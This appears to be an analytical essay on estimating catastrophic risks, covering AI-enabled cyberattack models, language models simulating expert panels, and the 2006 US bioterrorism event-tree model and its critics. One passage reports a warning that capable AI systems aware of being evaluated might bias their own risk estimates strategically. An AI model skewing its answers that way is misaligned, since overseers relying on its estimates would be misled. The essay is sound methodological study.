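Noisy-OR works badly when causes reinforce one another, which *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes as normal in the networks it deals with. Suppose a stolen password gets an attacker into an account 5 percent of the time, and so does a stolen phone that receives the login codes, but having both works 90 percent of the time. Noisy-OR would put the chance with both at less than 10 percent, so a risk model built this way would badly underestimate the most dangerous combination.

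Leaving out the base rate, as Murray and colleagues do for simplicity, also lowers the estimate because it in effect gives every unlisted route a probability of zero. In the phishing example, a 10 percent chance of getting in by an unlisted route would raise the total from 0.58 to 0.62.

### What finer division gains and loses

Murray and colleagues still prefer to break the probability of a successful attack into probabilities for fairly narrow steps. Experts can judge one step more easily than a whole attack, which requires them to weigh many things at once. Narrow steps are also easier to match with tests of AI systems, since most benchmarks measure a narrow skill.

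Dividing an attack into small steps also shows where attackers most often fail. In the ransomware model, attackers without AI have more trouble gaining wider permissions on a machine they have entered than spreading to other machines. With the best AI of late 2025, they have more trouble spreading. A single probability for the whole attack would hide this change, which could affect where a firm spends its security budget.

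But a detailed model can miss routes that a broad question would cover. An expert who knows how often state hackers get into networks can use that knowledge without listing their methods, whereas a model that lists the methods counts only those on the list. Experts may also imagine different attacks. If one estimate assumes that the attackers trick an employee and the next assumes that they exploit a server flaw, the product of the two may not correspond to any real attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when they have data on how often attackers complete it but not on how.

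A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that dividing the estimate into steps improves the final figure, and suggested asking experts directly for the likely annual damage. Experts who answer that question can allow for effects that the steps leave out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses leading firms to improve their defences. The SaferAI team replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily. The team also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which dividing a question improved the answers, but conceded that the studies might not apply to its models. It has not compared the two approaches because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

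The commenter was unimpressed by the greater agreement. They argued that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, which the modellers have already decided for them. This is a good objection, because agreement on the parts is reassuring only if the experts also accept how the model combines them.

The accuracy of a detailed model depends heavily on whether the errors in its parts cancel out. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If they all go in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of about 58. An expert who guesses the product directly and is typically wrong by a factor of 5 would do slightly worse than the model if its errors are independent, and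 far better if they all go in the same direction.

Henrion's orchard study is one case for division. In some typical cases, the pathologist's direct judgement of a fungicide's value was much higher than the value the network calculated. After examining the network's reasoning, the pathologist accepted the lower value. But one expert's change of mind is weaker evidence than data on what happened to actual trees.

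### What the estimates cost

The ransomware model has ten factors, and the experts had to estimate each for five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, all with written reasons. To save work, Murray and colleagues do not ask how AI would change a probability that is already at least 85 percent. Even so, experts can need up to a month of part-time work for a model with tens of parameters.

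SaferAI says the ransomware estimates cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, covering all 560 combinations of attacker, target and method would cost $5.6 million, which a government could afford. But a single panel working through them one at a time would need 86 years. Few people are qualified to serve on more panels, so the shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle than money.

More questions do not always produce more information. Murray and colleagues report that one expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Experts whose answers were far from the group average arguably should have given wider ranges. The team found that the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged only 0.38.

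Some risk studies in other industries have been much more detailed. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 US study of five nuclear plants in which several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of parameters. That effort makes sense for reactors that will run for decades with much the same design. AI systems change within months, so a similar study of them could be out of date before it was finished.

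### Checking detail without outcomes

The lack of past AI catastrophes also makes it hard to tell whether extra detail improves a model. A model with five parameters and one with fifty may produce very different risk estimates, and there are no outcomes to check them against. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justified more complexity, and worried that fine detail would make the results look more accurate than they are.

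Analysts often turn to sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input across its plausible range to see how much the result moves. If the result barely changes, a rough estimate will do. Henrion gives a simple measure for a link from x to y:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \text{not } x)$$

In a chain of causes, an error in the probability of one event carries over to the next, multiplied by how much the first event changes the probability of the second. The size of that change is below 1 whenever the link is uncertain, so errors shrink along the chain. If the change is 0.5 at each of three links, an error of 0.2 in the probability of the first event shifts the probability of the last by only 0.025.

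This is less comforting for rare catastrophes, where small absolute errors can be large in proportion. If a catastrophe requires a chain of events, and the first has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the risk is ten times higher, however long the chain.

Errors can also grow when a network infers a cause from evidence, as a threshold network does when it uses test results to estimate how dangerous an AI system is. In Henrion's example, weather records made it 95 percent likely that cold had damaged trees in a region, but nobody had reported damage. A pathologist estimated a 2.5 percent chance that real damage would go unreported, and the network then gave a 33 percent chance of damage. If the pathologist had estimated 10 percent, the network would have given 67 percent. The same problem could arise if tests suggested that an AI system was dangerous but nobody had reported harm from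 it.

Sensitivity analysis can show which parameters matter within a model, but not whether their values are right or whether the model omits something more important. Jackson and colleagues suggest also checking whether the parameters keep the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. A stable order suggests that the model is internally consistent, but a wrong model can be too.

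The best available substitute for checking a model against outcomes is to test parts of it. In an uplift study, researchers might give some novices an AI system and compare their success at a hacking task with that of novices without one. They can then compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin. One of their models also predicts that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks in which it locks a firm's data and threatens to publish it. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice, but they could not easily attribute it to AI, because AI systems and attack patterns are both changing quickly.

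### Language models in place of experts

Simulated experts could remove much of the cost. Like Murray and colleagues, Lorenz and Fritz had a language model play five specialists, but they added a discussion in which another instance of the model summarised the arguments without naming the specialists, who then revised their estimates.

Real catastrophe risks have no known answers, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested single-round panels on a similar problem that does, predicting the scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Using the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of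 the agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, which suggests that the panels were using knowledge about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

They also repeated an earlier study by Murray's team, in which two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware with the help of AI. The two panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same one by 12.8. So a simulated panel can be as close to a human panel as another human panel is. But when the human panels disagree this much, matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

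The simulated panels did worse on questions that matter a great deal for catastrophes. They diverged from human experts on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, and on the distant future. In a repeat of a study of melting ice sheets, they estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' estimate. For 2300, the two AI systems' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

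The panels also estimated their own uncertainty poorly. In the benchmark tests, their ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. In the repeat of the ransomware study, discussion reduced the average difference between specialists played by the same AI system to 0.5 points, while the same specialist played by different systems still differed by 4.4 points. Five specialists played by one system may therefore be closer to one opinion than to five. Running panels on several systems would give a better idea of the disagreement, and newer systems may be more accurate.

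A major advantage of simulated panels is that analysts can rerun them. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels gave surprisingly low estimates of the cost of a ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated specialists had averaged over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 percent of the human median. To put the reworded question to a human panel, they would have had to bring the experts back.

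Using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that as these systems become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their answers may become biased, perhaps strategically. Officials may also trust them less than equally accurate human experts. The 2026 results are not fully independent of the earlier work, because Fritz also co-authored the cyber damage models.

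These results weaken the argument from cost but not the argument from evidence. Filling in a thousand parameters is now feasible, but it adds no new observations of attackers, and the parameters are still correlated. Analysts could sensibly use simulated experts to fill in a model roughly, then find the few parameters that most affect the decision and send those to human experts or test them in trials. They would need to widen the simulated ranges before choosing these parameters, or they might dismiss one that matters.

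### When another parameter is worth having

Henrion included a variable in the orchard network only if it seemed likely to affect the decision about fungicide. Risk modellers can use the same test and also require that someone can estimate the new parameter better than the broader quantity it replaces.

In the blackout example, halving the attackers' chance of reaching the control software saved $50 million a year, while cutting their chance of causing a blackout by a quarter saved $25 million. Suppose the first measure works by blocking the route through the company's office network, and analysts assumed that half of the attackers who reach the software use that route. They could add the true share as a parameter. The first measure is still the better choice if that share is above a quarter and the blocked attackers do not switch to another route.

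If the share in incident reports ranges from 40 to 60 percent, the new parameter cannot change the choice and the simpler model is good enough. If the range is 10 to 60 percent, the parameter could change the choice, so the company should look for better data. If there are no reports and experts can only guess, the analysts might as well give the measure's effect a wider range. For a threshold, the parameter matters if its plausible values could move the estimate across the limit.

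This test can favour a broad model over a narrow one. Barrett's comparison of asteroid tracking with food stockpiles needed only a few rough ranges to show that including nuclear war could change the recommendation. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues concede that there may be too little data to fill a complex network even for cyber threats, where records are better than for most AI risks. Critics also objected to the complexity of the US government's 2006 bioterrorism model, though it too covered a single class of threat.

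## The 2006 US bioterrorism model and the dispute over it

The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006 is the best documented case of a government building one very large model of a catastrophic risk. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classified the full report, but DHS and the outside scientists who reviewed it published long accounts of how the model worked and where they thought the other side was mistaken.

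In 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide spending on biodefence. For these assessments, DHS and its contractor Battelle, a research institute, adapted the event trees that engineers use for nuclear reactors.

### Seventeen stages and a billion paths

The model covered deliberate releases of 28 biological agents, including anthrax, in the United States between 2006 and 2010. Officials mainly wanted DHS to sort the agents into groups by risk so they could decide which most needed research and new medicines. The model was far narrower in scope than Baum and Barrett's plan, but it was extremely detailed.

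The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists the 17 stages of the event tree. The first stage is how often each of four kinds of group starts an attack. In the second, the attackers choose one of eight kinds of target, such as a large building or the food supply, and in the third they choose a biological agent. Later stages cover how they acquire, produce, transport and release it, with four points at which the authorities might stop them. Stage 16 allows for repeated attacks, and stage 17 covers whether anyone detects the release. A separate set of models then estimates how many people die.

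Multiplying the branches at every stage gives just over a billion paths, or about 36 million for each agent. Most of them end without an attack. In slides for the reviewers, DHS (2008) counted about 870,000 paths for anthrax that could end in an attack. The reviewers, citing the 2006 report, put the largest tree at 192,928 scenarios, so the two sides described the model's size differently. The full tree was too large to solve in one piece, so DHS solved a separate tree for each of the 28 agents and combined the results.

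Once attackers had chosen an agent, a typical path had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion and might kill tens of thousands of people. A path with that probability and 20,000 deaths adds 0.000002 expected deaths to the agent's total.

The tree needed more than 3,000 probability distributions, which came mostly from experts at Battelle. For the choice of agent, intelligence analysts ranked the 28 agents, mainly by how familiar terrorists were with them. Battelle scored the same agents on how easy they were to acquire, how lethal and how stable. DHS then combined the two:

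$$P(\text{agent}) \propto (\text{analysts' score})^{0.6} \times (\text{Battelle's score})^{0.4}$$

If the analysts score one agent twice as high as a second and Battelle scores it half as high as the second, the first agent's calculated likelihood is about 15 percent higher than the second's.

There were 32 combinations of group and target, each with 28 possible agents, so a full set of estimates would have required 896. DHS instead used one score per agent for all 32 combinations, replaced it with zero where an agent could not work, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Washburn (2008) pointed out in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an outside assessment for the reviewers, that the result need not match what the experts meant. For example, experts might think attackers are equally likely to choose agents X and Y. If there are two equally likely targets and Y works only against the first, rescaling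 makes X certain whenever attackers choose the second. X then has a 75 percent chance overall instead of 50.

DHS ran the model 500 times, drawing new branch probabilities each time. For each agent, it calculated the average number of expected deaths and the 5th and 95th percentiles. It divided these figures by the total risk before reporting them, so the averages for the 28 agents added up to 1. An agent with a score of 0.2 accounted for a fifth of the risk, but readers could not tell how many deaths a year the total represented.

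### The objections to detail

In 2006, DHS commissioned a review from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) was fairly mild, and DHS later quoted its verdict of "adequate but incomplete". The final review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was much harsher. The committee alleged mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needless complexity, models far more detailed than the data could support, and an incorrect account of how terrorists behave. The last of its 13 recommendations was that nobody should base decisions on the model until DHS had fixed these faults, overseen by an independent panel.

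One recommendation was to replace the probability distributions with single probabilities. As in the dispute over Carlsmith's six probabilities, expected harm depends only on the average of each uncertain figure. The committee showed that the same is true of the chance of any given number of deaths. If branch i has an uncertain probability p_i, then

$$P(x \text{ deaths}) = \sum_i E(p_i)\, P(x \text{ deaths} \mid \text{branch } i)$$

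where E(p_i) is the average value of p_i. The committee therefore considered the rest of each distribution wasted effort.

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. It argued that without the distributions, officials would have seen a strict ranking from 1 to 28 and might have believed it. The ranges showed which agents clearly differed in risk, and DHS used them to sort the agents into tiers. Removing the distributions would also have saved little time, because solving the whole tree took minutes and most of the computing time went to the models of deaths and illness.

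DHS has the stronger argument here, since an average cannot show whether the agents ranked third and eighth really differ. But its ranges were also incomplete because, as Washburn noted, they reflected uncertainty about the probabilities but not the role of chance in how an attack turns out, which is especially large for contagious diseases.

The committee also proposed dropping the first stage and the one for repeated attacks, and suggested that DHS might merge others, such as the five that describe production. It conceded that the separate stages might match the signs that the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center look for, but nobody had briefed it on that.

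Another recommendation concerned models of contagious disease that follow people through exposure, infection and recovery. The committee thought DHS's version needed more data than anyone had. DHS replied that the committee had examined the wrong model. The version the committee criticised came from a presentation about plans for 2008, whereas the 2006 assessment had used this type of model for only 6 of the 28 agents. The review's reasoning also closely followed an email from the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had heard most of that one presentation. DHS printed passages from the email and the draft together, and they are nearly identical.

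This serious complaint about the review undermines the recommendation as a criticism of the 2006 results. It is a weaker defense of what DHS planned to do next, because the department was considering the same type of model for all the agents.

The best public evidence about the value of the event tree's detail comes from DHS, which also ran a much simpler analysis that scored the agents against several criteria. The simpler analysis confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the tree's priorities. DHS took the match as support for the tree and complained that the committee had given the simpler analysis only three sentences. But the match could equally support the committee, because it suggests that the tree's 17 stages altered only a fifth to a quarter of the list. There were no attacks on this scale to show whether those changes were improvements. The two analyses may also have agreed partly because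 they used some of the same expert opinions.

### Rankings and the choice of defences

The committee objected that the DHS results were of little use because they divided each agent's risk by the total, a problem that had little to do with the number of stages in the model. It imagined that the United States developed cheap detectors for biological agents and used them, with better quarantine, to cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. The total risk would also fall by two-thirds, so no figure in the DHS results would change.

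DHS replied that White House officials had told the committee they wanted relative risks, and that removing the division would take "a push of a button". It also published emails in which a committee member, Stephen Pollock, helped its staff devise a better measure of relative risk. The emails make the committee's surprise at the practice hard to understand. But an official cannot tell from relative risks how many deaths a programme would prevent, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend.

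Ranking the agents one by one can also hide measures that work against many of them, as the committee and Washburn both warned. Suppose one cheap measure would prevent most deaths from ten contagious agents, each with 2 percent of the risk, while an expensive vaccine would work only against an agent with 15 percent. The vaccine's target would be at the top of the chart, but the cheap measure would address 20 percent of the risk. Despite its size, the model shared this weakness with narrow models of single hazards, because its results were organised by agent instead of by what the government could do.

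Several other recommendations were meant to make the model easier to use and check. The committee asked for:

- a glossary of technical terms, and documents complete enough for scientists to review
- a version that could quickly test new assumptions, with more emphasis on managing risk
- a way to assess newly discovered threats
- estimates of economic, environmental and agricultural losses as well as deaths and illness.

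DHS did not dispute the value of most of this. It had already planned to include wider economic losses, but it objected to the committee citing their absence as a reason to discard the 2006 results.

### Which errors were real

The clearest mathematical error concerned repeated attacks. Suppose a group has carried out one successful attack, and each further attempt succeeds with probability λ until one fails. The expected number of successful attacks is

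$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \lambda}$$

which is 10 if λ is 0.9. The formula in the 2006 report gives 1.25. When the committee questioned it, Battelle supplied a second formula, which gives 91.

DHS admitted that both formulas were wrong. It described the first as a typing error that had not affected any calculation, but it had used the second in its calculations. The average value of λ in the model was 0.64 for agents produced in the United States and 0.56 for those produced abroad, so the second formula overstated the number of attacks by factors of about 2.1 and 1.7 respectively. DHS argued that this had no effect on the published results, because they gave each agent's risk as a share of the total, and an error that doubles every agent's risk leaves those shares unchanged.

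That is nearly right, but the two factors are not equal, so an agent that terrorists usually produced abroad could have scored somewhat too low relative to one they usually produced at home. At those average values, the distortion could be at most about 25 percent, which would matter only for agents with very similar scores. However, the error was harmless only because DHS divided by the total, a step the committee wanted it to abandon. Without that step, the absolute figures would have been roughly twice what they should have been.

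Correcting the formula would not settle whether λ should stay the same from one attack to the next. The committee expected almost every probability in the tree to change after a first attack, just as US security changed after September 11, 2001.

DHS denied the other alleged errors. The committee thought the method for drawing probabilities at a stage with several branches mishandled the requirement that they add up to 1. DHS explained that it split each such stage into a series of yes-or-no choices, which guarantees a total of 1. Washburn had already accepted that the totals were right but objected that, after the first branch, the values no longer followed the experts' ranges. For 2008, DHS planned a different method that would let experts see the resulting ranges and adjust them.

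The last dispute was over Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation that spreads its draws evenly across each parameter's range. Washburn and the committee doubted that it gave reliable percentiles. DHS cited the original papers to show that the estimates were unbiased, but admitted that it had not checked whether 500 runs were enough for the technique to reduce random error. On the public evidence, then, DHS made one definite mathematical mistake, which probably had little effect on the ranking, so the committee's description of the results as corrupted was too strong.

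### Terrorists' choices as chance events

The committee's most important criticism was that the model treated terrorists' decisions like equipment failures, even though attackers, unlike failing equipment, may look for the least protected target. The event tree used a fixed probability that attackers would choose a given agent. If scientists discovered that the agent was far deadlier than previously thought, or the government stockpiled a vaccine against it, that probability would stay the same unless someone asked the experts for a new estimate.

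Suppose, with invented figures, that terrorists choose agent X with probability 0.6 and agent Y with probability 0.4. An attack with X kills 1,000 people on average and one with Y kills 800, so expected deaths are 920. A vaccine halves the deaths from X. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall to 620 and the vaccine appears to save 300 lives. If the terrorists respond by always using Y, expected deaths fall only to 800 and the vaccine saves 120.

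DHS replied that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their estimates. It added that Pollock had agreed in a committee meeting that analysts could do this. DHS also thought the committee's alternatives overestimated terrorists by assuming they know which choices will kill the most people. Even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of sophisticated modelling. In its view, a better model would use the results that terrorists expect, but intelligence agencies have even less information about those than about what terrorists do.

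To support its defence of event trees, DHS commissioned a technical note from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a university centre on terrorism risk. The two also polled seven prominent risk analysts. John Garrick, Ralph Keeney, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, Robin Keller and Henry Willis agreed that event trees and similar probabilistic methods are useful for analysing terrorism risk. Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to supplement them with other approaches rather than replace them.

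If the committee meant to reject event trees altogether, the poll shows that it had no consensus behind it. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 model, because the seven respondents answered questions about the method in general and were not necessarily familiar with the model. The disagreement was also smaller than it looked. The committee called the method the wrong framework "as used in" the 2006 assessment, but it also recommended exploring other models "in addition to using event trees", which is close to what Bier and Haimes wanted.

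Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that every probability depends on what people know at the time. Analysts can estimate the chance of each attack given present defences, then estimate it again when the defences change. In 2010 they published a fuller argument with three colleagues, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS. The five called expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and maintained that probabilities for terrorism depend on current knowledge in fundamentally the same way as those for natural hazards or machines.

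This approach is reasonable for ranking present dangers but harder to use for choosing among defences, because each option could require new estimates of what terrorists would do. The model's size adds to the difficulty. Experts could feasibly revise five probabilities for each of ten defences, but revising even a few hundred of the 3,000 distributions each time would be a huge task.

### The same mistake in a model with two attacks

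Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered the 2010 defence with examples simple enough to work by hand. In one, an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, and plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or protect partly against both, cutting the deaths from each to 200,000.

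A simple analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But the attacker might first find out whether B will work and, if it won't (a 40 percent chance), try A instead. The table gives the expected number of lives each defence saves.

| Defence | Attacker cannot investigate | Attacker first learns whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on plan B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
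| Protect partly against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The better defence depends on what the attacker can learn, so a defender who estimates both chances of success perfectly may still choose badly. In another of their examples, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of five attacks and picks the one ranked third, which makes the ranking self-defeating.

These models have almost no detail, so the mistake cannot come from excessive size. If DHS had followed the committee's advice to merge stages and use single probabilities, but kept the choice of agent as a fixed input, its model would have been smaller and had the same fault. A large model could avoid the fault by calculating attackers' choices from what they know and want. Brown and Cox object to using expert probabilities in place of a model of the attacker's decision, not to expert probabilities as such.

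Adding detail sometimes solves the problem. Brown and Cox imagine records in which 46 percent of type A attacks succeed but only 11 percent of type B attacks do. In their example, elite teams carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary recruits carried out nearly all of the type B attacks, so the gap may reflect the attackers' skill. A defender who saw only the success rates would naturally worry more about A.

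| Attackers | Success rate of type A | Success rate of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

Type B is about twice as likely to succeed as type A, whichever group attempts it. If better defences against A made both groups switch to B, the share of successful attacks would rise. A model without a variable for skill would lead the defender to the wrong conclusion, and adding detail about how attackers transport or store their weapons would not correct it.

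### The committee's alternatives

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several ways to account for adversaries who choose their attacks. The cheapest is red teaming, in which people who have studied a terrorist group play its part and try to defeat the defenders. This can expose attacks that nobody had considered, but it does not show how to divide a budget.

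A second option keeps much of the 2006 tree but models each terrorist decision as a choice instead of a probability. In the new tree, terrorists pick the biological agent that would cause the most expected damage. Chance events, such as whether the police intervene, keep their probabilities.

The third option is an optimisation in three steps. The government chooses a defence, the attacker sees it and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. If d is the defence and a is the attack, the government solves

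$$\min_d \max_a \left(\text{damage}_{d,a} - \text{mitigation}_{d,a}\right)$$

where the last term is the most that the response can save. This puts the budget inside the model, so the result is a list of things to buy instead of a ranking of agents.

The two attacks described by Brown and Cox show the drawback of this caution. If the defender concentrates on preventing B, the worst attack is A, with 300,000 expected deaths. If the defender protects partly against both, the worst is B, with 120,000. The optimisation therefore selects partial protection. But if the attacker cannot investigate the defences and picks the plan more likely to succeed, concentrating on B would leave only 60,000 expected deaths. The committee accepted that its approach was conservative and called that good management. DHS had a fair point that terrorists might never identify the worst case.

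The committee also discussed game theory, which calculates the best choices for both sides together, but the version it considered could not yet handle a whole portfolio of defences. It acknowledged that each of these methods might be inadequate alone and suggested combining them. Its leading members were not neutral, because Gregory Parnell, the chair, had developed the decision tree and Gerald Brown had helped to develop the optimisation. Brown later wrote the 2011 paper with Cox.

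### What DHS did next

On its website, DHS (2008) promised to include all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in updates every two years. By then it had adopted some for the 2008 edition, which covered indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It had also budgeted for work on models of terrorists' decisions. But it kept reporting relative risks, using the method that Pollock had helped to devise. It also planned to add more agents and more elaborate models of consequences, although the committee had advised less detail.

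A 2007 presidential directive required DHS to produce an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism by June 2008 and update it at least every two years. The committee thought its alternatives to the 2006 method could be extended to these threats, and warned against using that method in its existing form for any of them.

Congress then asked for a broader evaluation. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) assessed the department's general concept of risk separately from the many analyses it had carried out. This distinction is useful in the bioterrorism case, where much of the argument was over whether a fault lay in event trees or in how DHS had used them.

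The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at whether anyone used the results. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), DHS used them directly in only 2 of 12 plans for responding to such attacks and indirectly in another seven. Planners for the two plans considered the results more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. GAO also found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of these assessments since 2004.

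## What separate models leave out

Separate models can each be accurate and still mislead an official who combines their results. Two teams may both overlook a cause their risks share, or each may assume that the other has covered an awkward scenario. Supporters of an integrated model think it would prevent such mistakes, but some also occur inside a single narrow model, and joining models does not always correct them.

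### Two catastrophes with one cause

Suppose that a war between major powers has a probability of 0.2, and that it would make two other catastrophes more likely (the figures are invented). Each catastrophe has a probability of 0.25 if there is a war and 0.05 if there isn't. The overall probability of each is

$$0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.09$$

Two teams that model one catastrophe each could both correctly arrive at 0.09. An official who treats the catastrophes as independent would then multiply 0.09 by 0.09 and get a 0.0081 chance that both happen. The true chance is

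$$0.2 \times 0.25^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0145$$

which is 79 percent higher. The official would also put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 0.1719, slightly above the true figure of 0.1655. Because the catastrophes tend to happen together, there are more futures in which neither happens.

How much these errors matter depends on the question. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.18 either way, so an official who only wants the average harm can safely add the two results, provided that two catastrophes together are no worse than the sum of their separate harms. Often they would be worse, because a country that could recover from either a pandemic or a failed harvest might not recover from both in the same decade. The chance of both then matters a great deal, and it is also the figure with the largest error.

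A shared cause is easy to confuse with a chain reaction, in which one catastrophe sets off the other. In the example, the second catastrophe has a probability of 0.16 if the first happens and 0.083 if it does not. If the first catastrophe caused this difference, preventing it would make the second less likely. But the war causes the difference, so preventing the first catastrophe would not make the second any less likely. The probabilities would be the same in both cases, so an official cannot tell from them which policy would work.

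AI could become a shared cause of this kind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. A fault in one widely used system might disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies at once. They do not estimate how likely this is, but they warn against judging the overall risk from one blocked pathway without first examining other pathways and shared weaknesses.

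### The same error inside a narrow model

The earlier example of a two-step attack showed that differences in attackers' skill can raise the chance of success from 25 to 41 percent. The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, each of which succeeds half the time on average. If the steps were independent, 3.1 percent of attacks would succeed. But if half the attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the answer is

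$$\frac{0.9^5 + 0.1^5}{2} \approx 29.5\%$$

Assuming independence makes the estimate more than nine times too low. The error is far larger than in the example of the two catastrophes, and it occurs within a model of one kind of attack, so joining that model to models of pandemics and nuclear war would not correct it.

A narrow model can avoid the error by including skill as a variable, or by having experts estimate each step only for attackers who have completed the earlier ones. With the second method, the correct estimates would be about 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, which multiply to 29.5 percent. The later probabilities are higher because most unskilled attackers have already failed. Murray and colleagues ask for estimates of this kind in their cyber models. They also specify the type of attacker in each model, which limits the variation in skill.

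They acknowledge that their models also leave out the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers. Attacks that are more likely to succeed should attract more attackers. Suppose there is an even chance of 10 attackers who each succeed 5 percent of the time or 30 who each succeed 15 percent of the time. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 20 × 0.10 = 2 successful attacks, but the true average is 2.5, halfway between 0.5 and 4.5.

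Murray and colleagues also expect to underestimate the total where a few attacks do enormous damage, because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. They suggest filling this gap with another narrow model, which would cover only the extreme cases.

### Scenarios that nobody modelled

Any set of chosen scenarios leaves out some of the risk. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on total risk. They also find no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, and for loss of control, analysts have no past cases from which to learn what they have missed.

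The omissions are unlikely to be random. Murray and colleagues concede that their preference for attacks with precedents could exclude new kinds, such as an AI agent using an AI worm against self-driving cars. They expected such attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months, but a selection based on a 12-month forecast needs frequent revision.

Separate assessments can also miss combined risk when each company assesses only its own AI systems. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) describes how a family of AI models could together exceed a risk threshold even though each one is below it. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe, and five companies each have a system that adds an independent 0.5 percent chance. Each company would correctly report that its system was within the limit, but the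 total annual risk would be about 2.5 percent.

A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $500 million of damage a year, and the modelled scenarios add up to $300 million. The missing scenarios might add more than $200 million, so the regulator cannot approve the system on this evidence. If the modelled scenarios added up to $600 million, the regulator could act at once, because the missing ones could only increase the total.

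Ranking protective measures is less demanding. If measure A saves $80 million a year in the modelled scenarios and measure B saves $50 million at the same cost, A is better unless B saves over $30 million a year more than A in the missing scenarios. That would be unlikely if both measures work against similar attacks, but much more likely if A blocks one method of attack while B, such as keeping backups offline, helps against many. An incomplete set of scenarios can therefore be good enough for ranking similar measures, but it tends to undervalue broad ones.

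Analysts can account for omitted paths by adding a leak term, the probability that at least one of them leads to catastrophe. It plays the same role for a whole model as the base rate does in the noisy-OR rule. If the modelled paths have a 2 percent chance of leading to catastrophe and the omitted ones independently have a 1 percent chance, the total is about 3 percent. The leak term is hard to estimate. In cybersecurity, analysts could check what share of last year's reported losses fell outside their scenarios. If it was 30 percent, they could divide the modelled loss by 0.7 as a first correction. Loss of control has no such records, so its leak term would be a guess.

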